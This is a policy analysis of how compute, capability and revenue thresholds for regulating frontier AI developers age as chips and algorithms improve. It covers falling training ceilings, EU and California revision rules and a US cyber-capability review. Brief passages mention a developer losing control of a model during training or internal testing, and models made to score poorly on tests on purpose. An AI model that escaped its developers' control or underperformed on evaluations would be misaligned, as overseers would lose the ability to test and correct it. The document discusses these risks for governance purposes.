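Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Anthropic was probably growing even faster. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Anthropic's income, at least, was keeping up with the cost of competing. The market could perhaps have supported more developers, but much of the new money went to companies already at the frontier.

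The physical supply of chips still leaves room for more developers. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15%, so the world had enough chips for six to ten developers of OpenAI's size. But most of those chips were already in use elsewhere, such as in recommendation systems and by smaller developers.

In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with a fifth of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. If each had 40%, no third developer could be the same size.

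Epoch presents this as a simple illustration, and the growth it describes probably can't continue to the end. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leaders used most of the chip supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if that investment more than doubled every year, which Epoch thinks would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise their compute would grow only as fast as chip production.

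The number of developers at the very top therefore looks more likely to stay near five, or to fall, than to grow to twelve. A licence that admitted the same five would have changed little in 2026. Licensing could matter more if spending at the frontier levelled off and other developers caught up, or if a government or a very rich company decided to enter regardless of profit.

### Developers one or two years behind

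High costs at the frontier do much less to limit the number of developers slightly behind it. Suppose the leader's spending on its largest run grows by a factor g each year, while the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of a × h, for better algorithms and cheaper hardware. A developer that can spend a fraction f of the leader's current budget can then afford what the leader built

log(1 ÷ f) ÷ log(g × a × h) years

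earlier. The following table uses Cottier and colleagues' 2.4 for g and 1.35 for h.

| Budget compared with the leader's | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 12 months behind | 9 months behind |
| One hundredth | 24 months behind | 19 months behind |

For example, a leader that spends $1 billion on a training run today spent about $420 million a year ago. With threefold algorithmic gains, a smaller developer can now match that older model for about $100 million. Staff and experiments add to both developers' costs, so they change the result only if they raise the smaller developer's costs by a larger proportion. The calculation also assumes that better methods help both equally, which is more realistic if the smaller developer's budget is a tenth of the leader's than if it is a hundredth.

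Ineffable's $1.1 billion would cover several $100 million runs, and many established companies and governments could raise as much. Compute would also allow for many developers below the largest scale. Based on Kumar and Manning's shares, there was enough training compute in 2024 for at most ten developers at the largest scale, but for as many as 91 at a tenth of that scale or more. Open-weight models were also only a short way behind the leading models in 2026, which suggests that a developer doesn't need a leader's budget to stay close. Their lag had widened only slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

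The same pattern followed GPT-4. In September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI still had a clear technical lead. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that users ranked above the original GPT-4. User rankings are a poor measure of dangerous capability, but they show how quickly general ability spread while frontier costs kept rising.

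## Raising a coverage threshold and lowering a ceiling

Keeping a compute threshold effective can mean raising it or lowering it, depending on its purpose. More developers pass any fixed threshold each year, so a legislature that wants a coverage threshold to apply to only a few of them has to keep raising it. A government that uses a ceiling to keep most developers from reaching a given capability has to keep lowering it, because the capability takes less compute each year.

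### How far apart the two lines move

In the median case of Kumar and Manning's forecast, 24 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and 27 exceed 10^27 by the end of 2028. A coverage threshold would have to rise tenfold in those two years, or 3.2-fold a year, to keep covering about the same number of models. A ceiling would have to fall by a factor of three each year if algorithmic efficiency improved by that factor each year. If both started at 10^26 FLOP, after three years the coverage threshold would be 3.2 × 10^27 and the ceiling 3.7 × 10^24, about 850 times lower.

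A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP fails both as a coverage threshold and as a ceiling. Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, the number of models above it rises from 24 to 81. Over the same two years, if efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer staying just under the threshold becomes able to build a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that figure is 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

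A single coverage threshold can't keep the list of covered developers both short and complete, because it would have to fall rather than rise to keep covering every model with a particular dangerous capability.

### A ceiling that starts at 10^26

To hold capability at the level that 10^26 FLOP could buy on the first day, the ceiling after t years has to be

10^26 ÷ a^t

where a is again the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The next table works this out for two rates and shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take to reach each ceiling. The times are based on Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, who calculate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP. They assume low-precision arithmetic, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast as in the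 earlier cost example.

| Years | Ceiling with threefold gains | Time on 16 H100s | Ceiling with sixfold gains | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 67 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 22 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.4 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
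| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10 months | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 days |

The first cuts would affect few developers, mainly the 12 organisations behind the 33 known models above 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would also forbid new training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues estimated that there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025. A ceiling of 4.6 × 10^23 would forbid new runs the size of any of these and of many smaller models, since Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23.

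As the ceiling falls, a rule that began by restraining a handful of rich companies would also have to restrain university laboratories and small firms. Nobody could reach 10^26 FLOP with half a million dollars' worth of chips. With sixfold gains, by year three those chips could reach the lowered ceiling in under a year, and by year five they could reach it in nine days.

### Proposals for a falling ceiling

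In a March 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called on governments to set a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use in training and to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." The ceiling would be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would also shut down the large chip clusters, track every graphics chip sold, and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling. He did not propose restricting research, so lowering the ceiling would have to offset better algorithms by itself. He also did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

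His aim, unlike that of a licensing scheme, is to have no capable developers, because he expects the first sufficiently powerful system to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). ControlAI's plan would also ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years at full speed to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit may be stricter than the training ceiling.

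If these limits stayed fixed and efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 after 4.2 years, and a developer could then build it without a licence. With sixfold yearly gains, this would happen after 2.6 years. The measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list for *A Narrow Path*, such as inspectors, kill switches and a register of chip locations, control hardware and would not slow these efficiency gains.

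Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with the same 10^27 ceiling for training and a separate limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. Its counting rules are stricter than usual, since a distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it learned from. Developers therefore could not use distillation, one of the main ways around a compute limit, to get under the ceiling, provided that inspectors can find out where the training data came from.

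The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, all of them at MIRI, has the lowest limits and the most detailed procedure for changing them.

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
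| Clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

A technical body would propose changes to these limits. Its director could lower a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either government could stop a cut from becoming permanent.

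MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and MIRI expected one or two years of algorithmic progress before any agreement came into force, so it chose a level well below the frontier models of 2025. A ceiling that started at 10^26 and fell by a factor of three each year would take more than four years to reach 10^24, so MIRI's proposal would in effect make those cuts on the first day.

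The most recent proposal, Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), builds on this one and adopts the same kind of regime. Barnett says the ceiling must fall whenever developers become able to train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. He recommends that governments prepare now, even if they don't yet want a ban, because they could hardly reverse algorithmic progress later.

### Restricting research so that the ceiling falls more slowly

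A ceiling on compute does little to slow the algorithmic progress that makes the ceiling less effective. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers had needed for their experiments on each. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. Nine needed almost no compute because they were mainly faster ways of doing the same calculation.

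These estimates leave out failed experiments, so the true requirements may have been higher. But researchers under a strict limit would use their compute more carefully. Experiments are getting larger, and if the trend continues, by 2028 the typical improvement that needs substantial compute will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop. A ceiling near that level might slow progress somewhat.

The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research directly. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this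 is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

A second safeguard covers methods that someone invents anyway. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a more efficient method would not help a developer who obeys the rules. The ceiling for lawful runs would have to fall only if regulators approved better methods or could not keep them out of monitored facilities.

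Nobody has tested how far such restrictions would slow progress. If, for instance, they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, a ceiling that started at 10^26 would have to fall only to 4.6 × 10^25 after three years, rather than to 3.7 × 10^24. AI systems that can do research themselves would make the restrictions much less effective, because governments could not rely on watching a few thousand people.

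### Objections to a falling ceiling

A ceiling that keeps falling eventually reaches hardware that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues concede that, at threefold gains a year, consumer computers would in time become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett's end point in *The Closing Window* is a single consumer graphics chip that can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable at that point.

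Enforcement would fail well before that, because inspectors have to find the hardware first. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s in satellite images, since it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

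At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold each year, a developer could reproduce it in the same time with about 370 chips after three years. If it fell sixfold each year, the developer would need only about 46. Inspectors could then have to find something the size of a container instead of a large data centre.

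The best response is to restrict research, as the MIRI agreement does, to slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Another is to monitor more hardware than necessary from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that the amount of monitored compute must either expand over time or begin large. The 16-chip limit makes it large from the start, although MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters that small.

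Regulators would also have trouble knowing how far to lower the ceiling, because estimates of efficiency gains differ widely. If a regulator lowered it threefold a year while the true gain was sixfold, the ceiling would be eight times too high after three years. If the true gain was sixteenfold, it would be about 150 times too high. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, so a regulator following a fixed schedule would have fallen that far behind.

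A low starting point leaves room for such mistakes. Suppose the aim is to keep everyone below what 10^26 FLOP could achieve at the start, and the ceiling begins at 10^24. If the regulator lowers the ceiling to offset threefold annual gains but actual gains are sixfold, the margin lasts 6.6 years. With sixteenfold gains, it lasts less than three. The technical body could also use monitored runs to compare models of the same size over time, which should give it better evidence of progress than regulators have today. But these comparisons would reveal little about methods that developers kept secret.

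Another difficulty is that every cut makes some lawful activity illegal. With threefold gains, a company could legally train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year but would break the law by repeating the run a year later. Scher and colleagues point to precedents for cuts below existing levels. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. These treaties show that governments will sometimes give up what they already have, but the cuts applied to the governments' own weapons, and the negotiators knew the final limits when they signed. A falling ceiling would bind private companies and have no fixed end.

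The loss is smaller than it looks from the numbers, though. If the regulator measures efficiency correctly, companies can reach the same capability under the lower ceiling as under the old one, and they lose only the improvement they had expected. The MIRI agreement also lets people go on using existing models, and it allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The exception for existing models is unavoidable where developers have published the weights, since a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few.

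A ceiling might be worth its drawbacks even if it is bound to fail within a few years. Scher and colleagues argue that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, although they want the option of a much longer one because they don't know how long the safety problems will take to solve. Barnett accepts that restrictions delay the benefits of AI along with its risks. A short delay is therefore most worthwhile if governments and researchers have a definite plan for using the time.

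### How long a ceiling keeps its effect

A ceiling stops protecting against a capability once someone can develop it in secret. The time this takes depends on the largest cluster that can stay hidden and on the rate of algorithmic progress. If a hidden cluster can complete K operations in a year, it can reproduce what 10^26 FLOP could buy at the start after

log(10^26 ÷ K) ÷ log(a) years

At the speed used above, one H100 completes about 3.1 × 10^22 operations a year. The table gives the result in years. The 1.3-fold column applies if research restrictions mostly work, and the other columns apply if there are no restrictions or they fail.

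| Largest hidden cluster | 1.3-fold gains | Threefold gains | Sixfold gains | Sixteenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 H100s | 13 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 16 H100s | 20 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 H100 | 31 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Without research restrictions, even very good detection keeps the ceiling effective for only two to five years. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year makes the ceiling last about four times as long. Detecting clusters as small as 100 chips, rather than 1,000, adds about two years if progress is threefold a year and just over one year if it is sixfold.

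Detection may be worse than assumed in any row. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to conceal a site might hide 10,000 H100s or more, enough to exceed 10^26 FLOP in about four months. If so, the ceiling would fail from the start.

Starting with a lower ceiling doesn't lengthen these periods, because a developer in hiding ignores the ceiling. The periods are longer if the dangerous capability takes more compute to begin with. If it would take 10^28 FLOP today, the ceiling lasts another 4.2 years with threefold gains and another 2.6 years with sixfold gains.

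Better chips would shorten the periods, since a container could hold more computing power each year. The calculation also assumes that every developer has to hide, but a developer in a country outside the agreement would not have to. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

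## Thresholds that move with the frontier or follow capability

A legislature that expects its FLOP threshold to become outdated can tie it to the size of the largest training run, require officials to revise it periodically, or replace it with tests of what each model can do. Governments have adopted versions of the last two, but the first seems to exist only as a proposal.

### A line at one tenth of the largest run

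Kumar and Manning describe a frontier-relative threshold that a regulator would reset every three months. Each quarter, it would apply to every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model that existed when the quarter began. They forecast how many new models a year would fall within this distance of the frontier, and within a shorter and a longer distance. The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

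| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within a factor of about 32 | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

By contrast, their medians for a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP imply 7 new models in 2025 and about 34 in 2028.

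The flat medians follow largely from how the forecast works. It gives about 90% of each year's training compute to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and a typical model in that range is about a third of the largest one's size (1 ÷ √10). If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of models in the range is therefore roughly

0.9 ÷ (s ÷ √10) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

A share of 50% allows five or six models, and a share of 5% allows more than fifty. Kumar and Manning draw this share, s, from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, so the projected count should stay about the same. They estimate that about 15 models a year will be near the frontier if training stays about as concentrated as they assume, but they do not predict that it will.

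Past counts have been less steady than the forecast. In their data, 7 models came within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The same method gives 31 for 2024, when GPT-4o used only about a tenth of the year's compute. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 ranged from 3 such models to 56. A frontier-relative threshold removes the growth in numbers caused by the frontier rising further above a fixed threshold, but not the growth caused by more companies keeping up.

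A threshold that moves with the frontier would have covered few developers in mid-2025. Only five organisations then had a model trained with at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute, compared with twelve above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### The models that become exempt

A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the list of covered models short, but models drop off the list without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario. After three years, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would be 97 times higher. The last two columns of the next table show what a developer just under the threshold could build, measured by the compute the same model would have needed at the start, if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year.

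| Years | Line at one tenth | Equivalent with threefold gains | Equivalent with sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 4.9 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^30 |

A developer that repeated the Grok 4 run exactly would be exempt after 18 months. One that used better methods to reach the same capability with less compute would be exempt after 10 or 11 months, even if efficiency gains were only threefold. By the third year, the most capable exempt model could be as capable as one from a run 260 times the size of the run that first defined the frontier.

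According to Kumar and Manning, whether this matters depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to develop it or from its position relative to the frontier. The second view has some merit in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a better model to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but much less for biological weapons.

A frontier-relative threshold could also serve as a ceiling, with a licence required for any training run above a tenth the size of the largest. Companies without a licence could then lawfully stay less than a year behind the leaders, because their limit would rise each time a licence holder trained a larger model. Such a rule might preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as their training runs kept growing, but it would only delay unlicensed companies from reaching any particular dangerous capability.

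### Finding the largest run

A regulator can't set a threshold at one tenth of the largest training run without knowing how large that run was, and companies now seldom publish the figure. Without new figures, the threshold stays fixed. Grok 4 was still the largest run in Epoch's public data in late 2026, so a regulator relying on that data would have left the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP for more than a year. The trend in training compute implied a threshold of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026.

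Even with the old figure, outside estimates of xAI's largest training run vary so much that the threshold could fall anywhere between the European and American ones.

A law could instead require developers to report their largest training runs confidentially, and the regulator could publish only the resulting threshold. Anyone could multiply the threshold by ten to get the size of the largest run, but they wouldn't learn which company ran it. Developers outside the regulator's reach might not report. If one of them had trained the largest model, the threshold would be too low and would cover more domestic developers than intended.

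A proposal with a different purpose may supply some of the records this requires. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every computing job and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how their compute divides between research that advances capabilities, serving customers and other uses. A third party would audit the figures. The log would record each research job's owner, chip type, hours used, code and data. The published shares wouldn't reveal the size of any single run, but an auditor with access to the logs could probably add up the hours a run used.

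Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could hold the error in the shares to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but nobody has shown that this is achievable. If an auditor could measure the largest run about that accurately, it would be a large improvement on today's outside estimates, which are commonly wrong by a factor of two. Dean and Larsen also warn that a company could run some of its work on computers outside the audit. A developer could hide a large run in the same way.

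### Europe's power to revise

The EU AI Act allows its 10^25 threshold to be changed without reopening the Act. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission would do so by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

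The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and the two reasons Article 51 gives for changing it can conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the Commission wants to keep the list of covered models short.

The Commission has had advice on the question since October 2025, when its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on how the Act treats general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), their subjects included compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, the number of people a model reaches, changes in a model's behaviour, and ways to identify high-impact capabilities. That range suggests that the Commission was considering more than a new number for the compute threshold.

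Six months later, in April 2026, it had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months, which fits Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 more during 2026. The threshold still appears to have been 10^25 in late 2026, three years after negotiators agreed on it.

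Bertuzzi describes the delay as a conflict between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable, and both options have drawbacks. Raising the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 would have cut the number of developers above it from twelve to between one and four. The companies released from the duties would have prepared for them needlessly, and some of their models would have been as capable as those that persuaded legislators to act in 2023. The Commission avoids that choice if it leaves the threshold alone, but the number of developers above it then grows every year.

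### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's definitions of frontier models, frontier developers and large frontier developers.

The department must consider how well a developer can tell, before it begins to train or deploy a model, whether the definitions will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies, as well as similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. Where federal law or regulation has its own definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

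The department took written comments until 1 June 2026 and said it would publish them all with the senders' names. It can only recommend changes, so a new threshold would need a new statute. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can change the threshold itself unless someone blocks it.

The instructions lean towards a rising threshold. SB 53 calls for definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and to developers who are at the frontier. If the department followed this literally, it would raise the threshold each time the frontier moved, with the same result as a frontier-relative threshold reset once a year. The department isn't expressly required to consider how dangerous the newly exempt models would be, though its general duty to assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes allows it to do so.

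However, if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its threshold of 10^26, the duty to align with federal law would give California a reason to keep its own threshold where it is, no matter how many developers had crossed it.

Annual revision is frequent enough to limit the drift. If the American threshold has to rise 3.2-fold a year to keep the number of covered models steady, a threshold revised every year is never too low by much more than a factor of three, while one revised every three years ends up too low by a factor of more than thirty. But each revision has to take effect on time, and a department that can only recommend revisions can't ensure that.

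### Testing what a model can do

Both kinds of moving threshold are still based on compute, so neither would cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which reached a new level of reasoning with less compute than the European threshold. A capability trigger applies duties to a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

The AI Act has a trigger that partly follows capability. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and the number of users. Some of these measure reach rather than capability, so a popular model could qualify more easily than an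 obscure one with the same abilities.

The United States has gone further with President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains no compute threshold. It orders officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what level of performance makes a model a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, makes each designation after consulting other officials. The process measures only cyber capability, so a model whose sole danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

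Designation alone imposes no duty. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development would qualify. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Under a separate clause, the section cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing.

In practice, the line between a voluntary review and a licence is less clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. She points out that, in the order's first two months, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks.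 If officials can stop a release by other means, a designation could matter a great deal even though the order attaches no penalty to it.

### What secrecy adds to the difficulty

Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August 2026 but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither officials nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who has taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model. Conner noted that outsiders still didn't know in mid-October which models the framework covered.

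There is a good reason for some secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that published benchmarks could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. But she adds that secrecy leaves smaller companies and researchers with no way to learn the threshold or whether officials apply it consistently. Even the developer may not learn its own result, since the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate." According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can't refuse the label even if it declines to join the programme.

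The NSA also has interests in the companies it assesses. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, while its parent, the Defense Department, is in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the NSA's judgement, so they have to trust an agency that is also a customer, though this doesn't show that any designation has been unfair.

Access to the rules may also be uneven. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up that has not seen the framework will find it harder to plan for.

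The framework may not follow capability consistently, because it applies only to closed models, according to an Axios report cited in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The best open-weight model was then about half a year behind the best closed ones on Epoch's cyber benchmarks. An open model could therefore escape review despite matching the capability that had triggered a closed model's designation months earlier. A trigger that excludes open models tracks what a few closed developers do more closely than how far the capability has spread.

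### Why the answer comes after training

The main drawback of a capability trigger is that a company can't test a model before training it, and publishing the benchmarks would not change that. The company can extrapolate from smaller models, but not reliably for practical abilities.

Executive Order 14409 partly solves this by letting developers ask about unfinished models. The answer would apply only to the version tested, and later training could change the result. A regulator would have to retest a model after each substantial change and watch for developers who make a model score poorly on purpose.

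The timing of designation matters more for the number of attempts than the inconvenience to companies does. By the time anyone designates a model, the developer has already built it, and staff may be using it inside the company. The order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners and don't limit earlier internal use. Designation therefore comes too late to prevent a catastrophe in which the developer loses control of a model during training or internal testing.

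### The designs against California's criteria

The table shows how well each design meets California's three practical criteria, whether it keeps the list of covered developers short, and whether it limits the number of capable developers.

| | Frontier-relative threshold | Number revised every year | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Only if the regulator publishes the line in time | Yes, until the next revision | No |
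| Simple to determine | Yes, once the line is public | Yes | No, it needs repeated tests |
| Verifiable from outside | Poorly, since both the developer's run and the largest run may be secret | Poorly, since the developer's run may be secret | Partly with public tests, not at all with classified ones |
| Keeps the covered list short | Probably | Only if the number keeps rising | No, if the standard stays fixed |
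| Limits capable developers | No | No, unless it is a ceiling that falls | No, unless officials can refuse |

A compute threshold revised every year best meets California's own criteria, but like a fixed threshold, it is hard to verify. In 2025, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic were above 10^26 operations, and revising the threshold wouldn't have helped them.

The capability trigger does worst on those criteria, but it is the only one of the designs that would show a regulator how many capable developers there are. Its list grows as more developers reach the dangerous level, so it stays accurate but becomes harder for an agency with limited staff to handle. The agency could shorten the list by making its tests harder each year, but older dangerous models would then become exempt, as they do under a frontier-relative threshold. If the standard were classified, the public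 would not find out that this had happened.

Combining a public threshold with secret tests can make up for some of these weaknesses. De Mooy suggests that the government keep its tests secret but publish a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so that developers know when to expect a review. She compares this to export controls, which have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The EU already has the powers for a similar arrangement, since it can use a public threshold to give companies notice and designate dangerous models that fall below it. However, the screen would have to be low enough to catch efficient models, and as dangerous capabilities require less compute, a low screen would also catch more harmless models.

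These thresholds keep the number of frontier developers small only if regulators can also refuse permission. A regulator could use a capability test to stop a developer from releasing a model or training it further, but by then there is already one more capable developer. To prevent that, the regulator would have to refuse permission before the training run, when it can assess only the compute, the funding and the applicant.

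## Dollar-cost and revenue thresholds

Several legislators have added a monetary threshold to their compute threshold, usually to spare smaller developers. A training-cost threshold applies to what a developer pays for the compute in a training run. A research-spending threshold applies to everything a company spends on developing AI in a year, including staff, failed experiments and models it never releases. A revenue threshold applies to what the company receives from customers in a year, whatever it sells.

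A developer can be above one threshold and below others. A start-up that spends $150 million on its largest training run and $900 million on research overall, but earns only $30 million in revenue, would exceed a $100 million training-cost threshold but not a $1 billion research-spending threshold or a $500 million revenue threshold.

### From training cost to revenue

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. It originally set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that the most common criticism of this threshold was that it would cover far more than frontier models as compute became cheaper. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million.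 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York's RAISE Act began with a similar pair of conditions. While the bill was in committee, an article from the American Enterprise Institute described it as covering models that met a compute threshold and cost at least $100 million to train. The Institute for Law & AI described it as covering laboratories that spend at least $100 million on training. These two tests could give different results, because a developer can stay under a per-model limit by training several cheaper models without reducing its total training spending.

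California meanwhile switched to a revenue threshold. Under SB 53, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the threshold was $100 million until the bill's supporters raised it in response to opposition. The same round of changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

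New York then adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act in December 2025. The threshold measures a company's revenue, not its spending, although Gluck calls it a "cost threshold."

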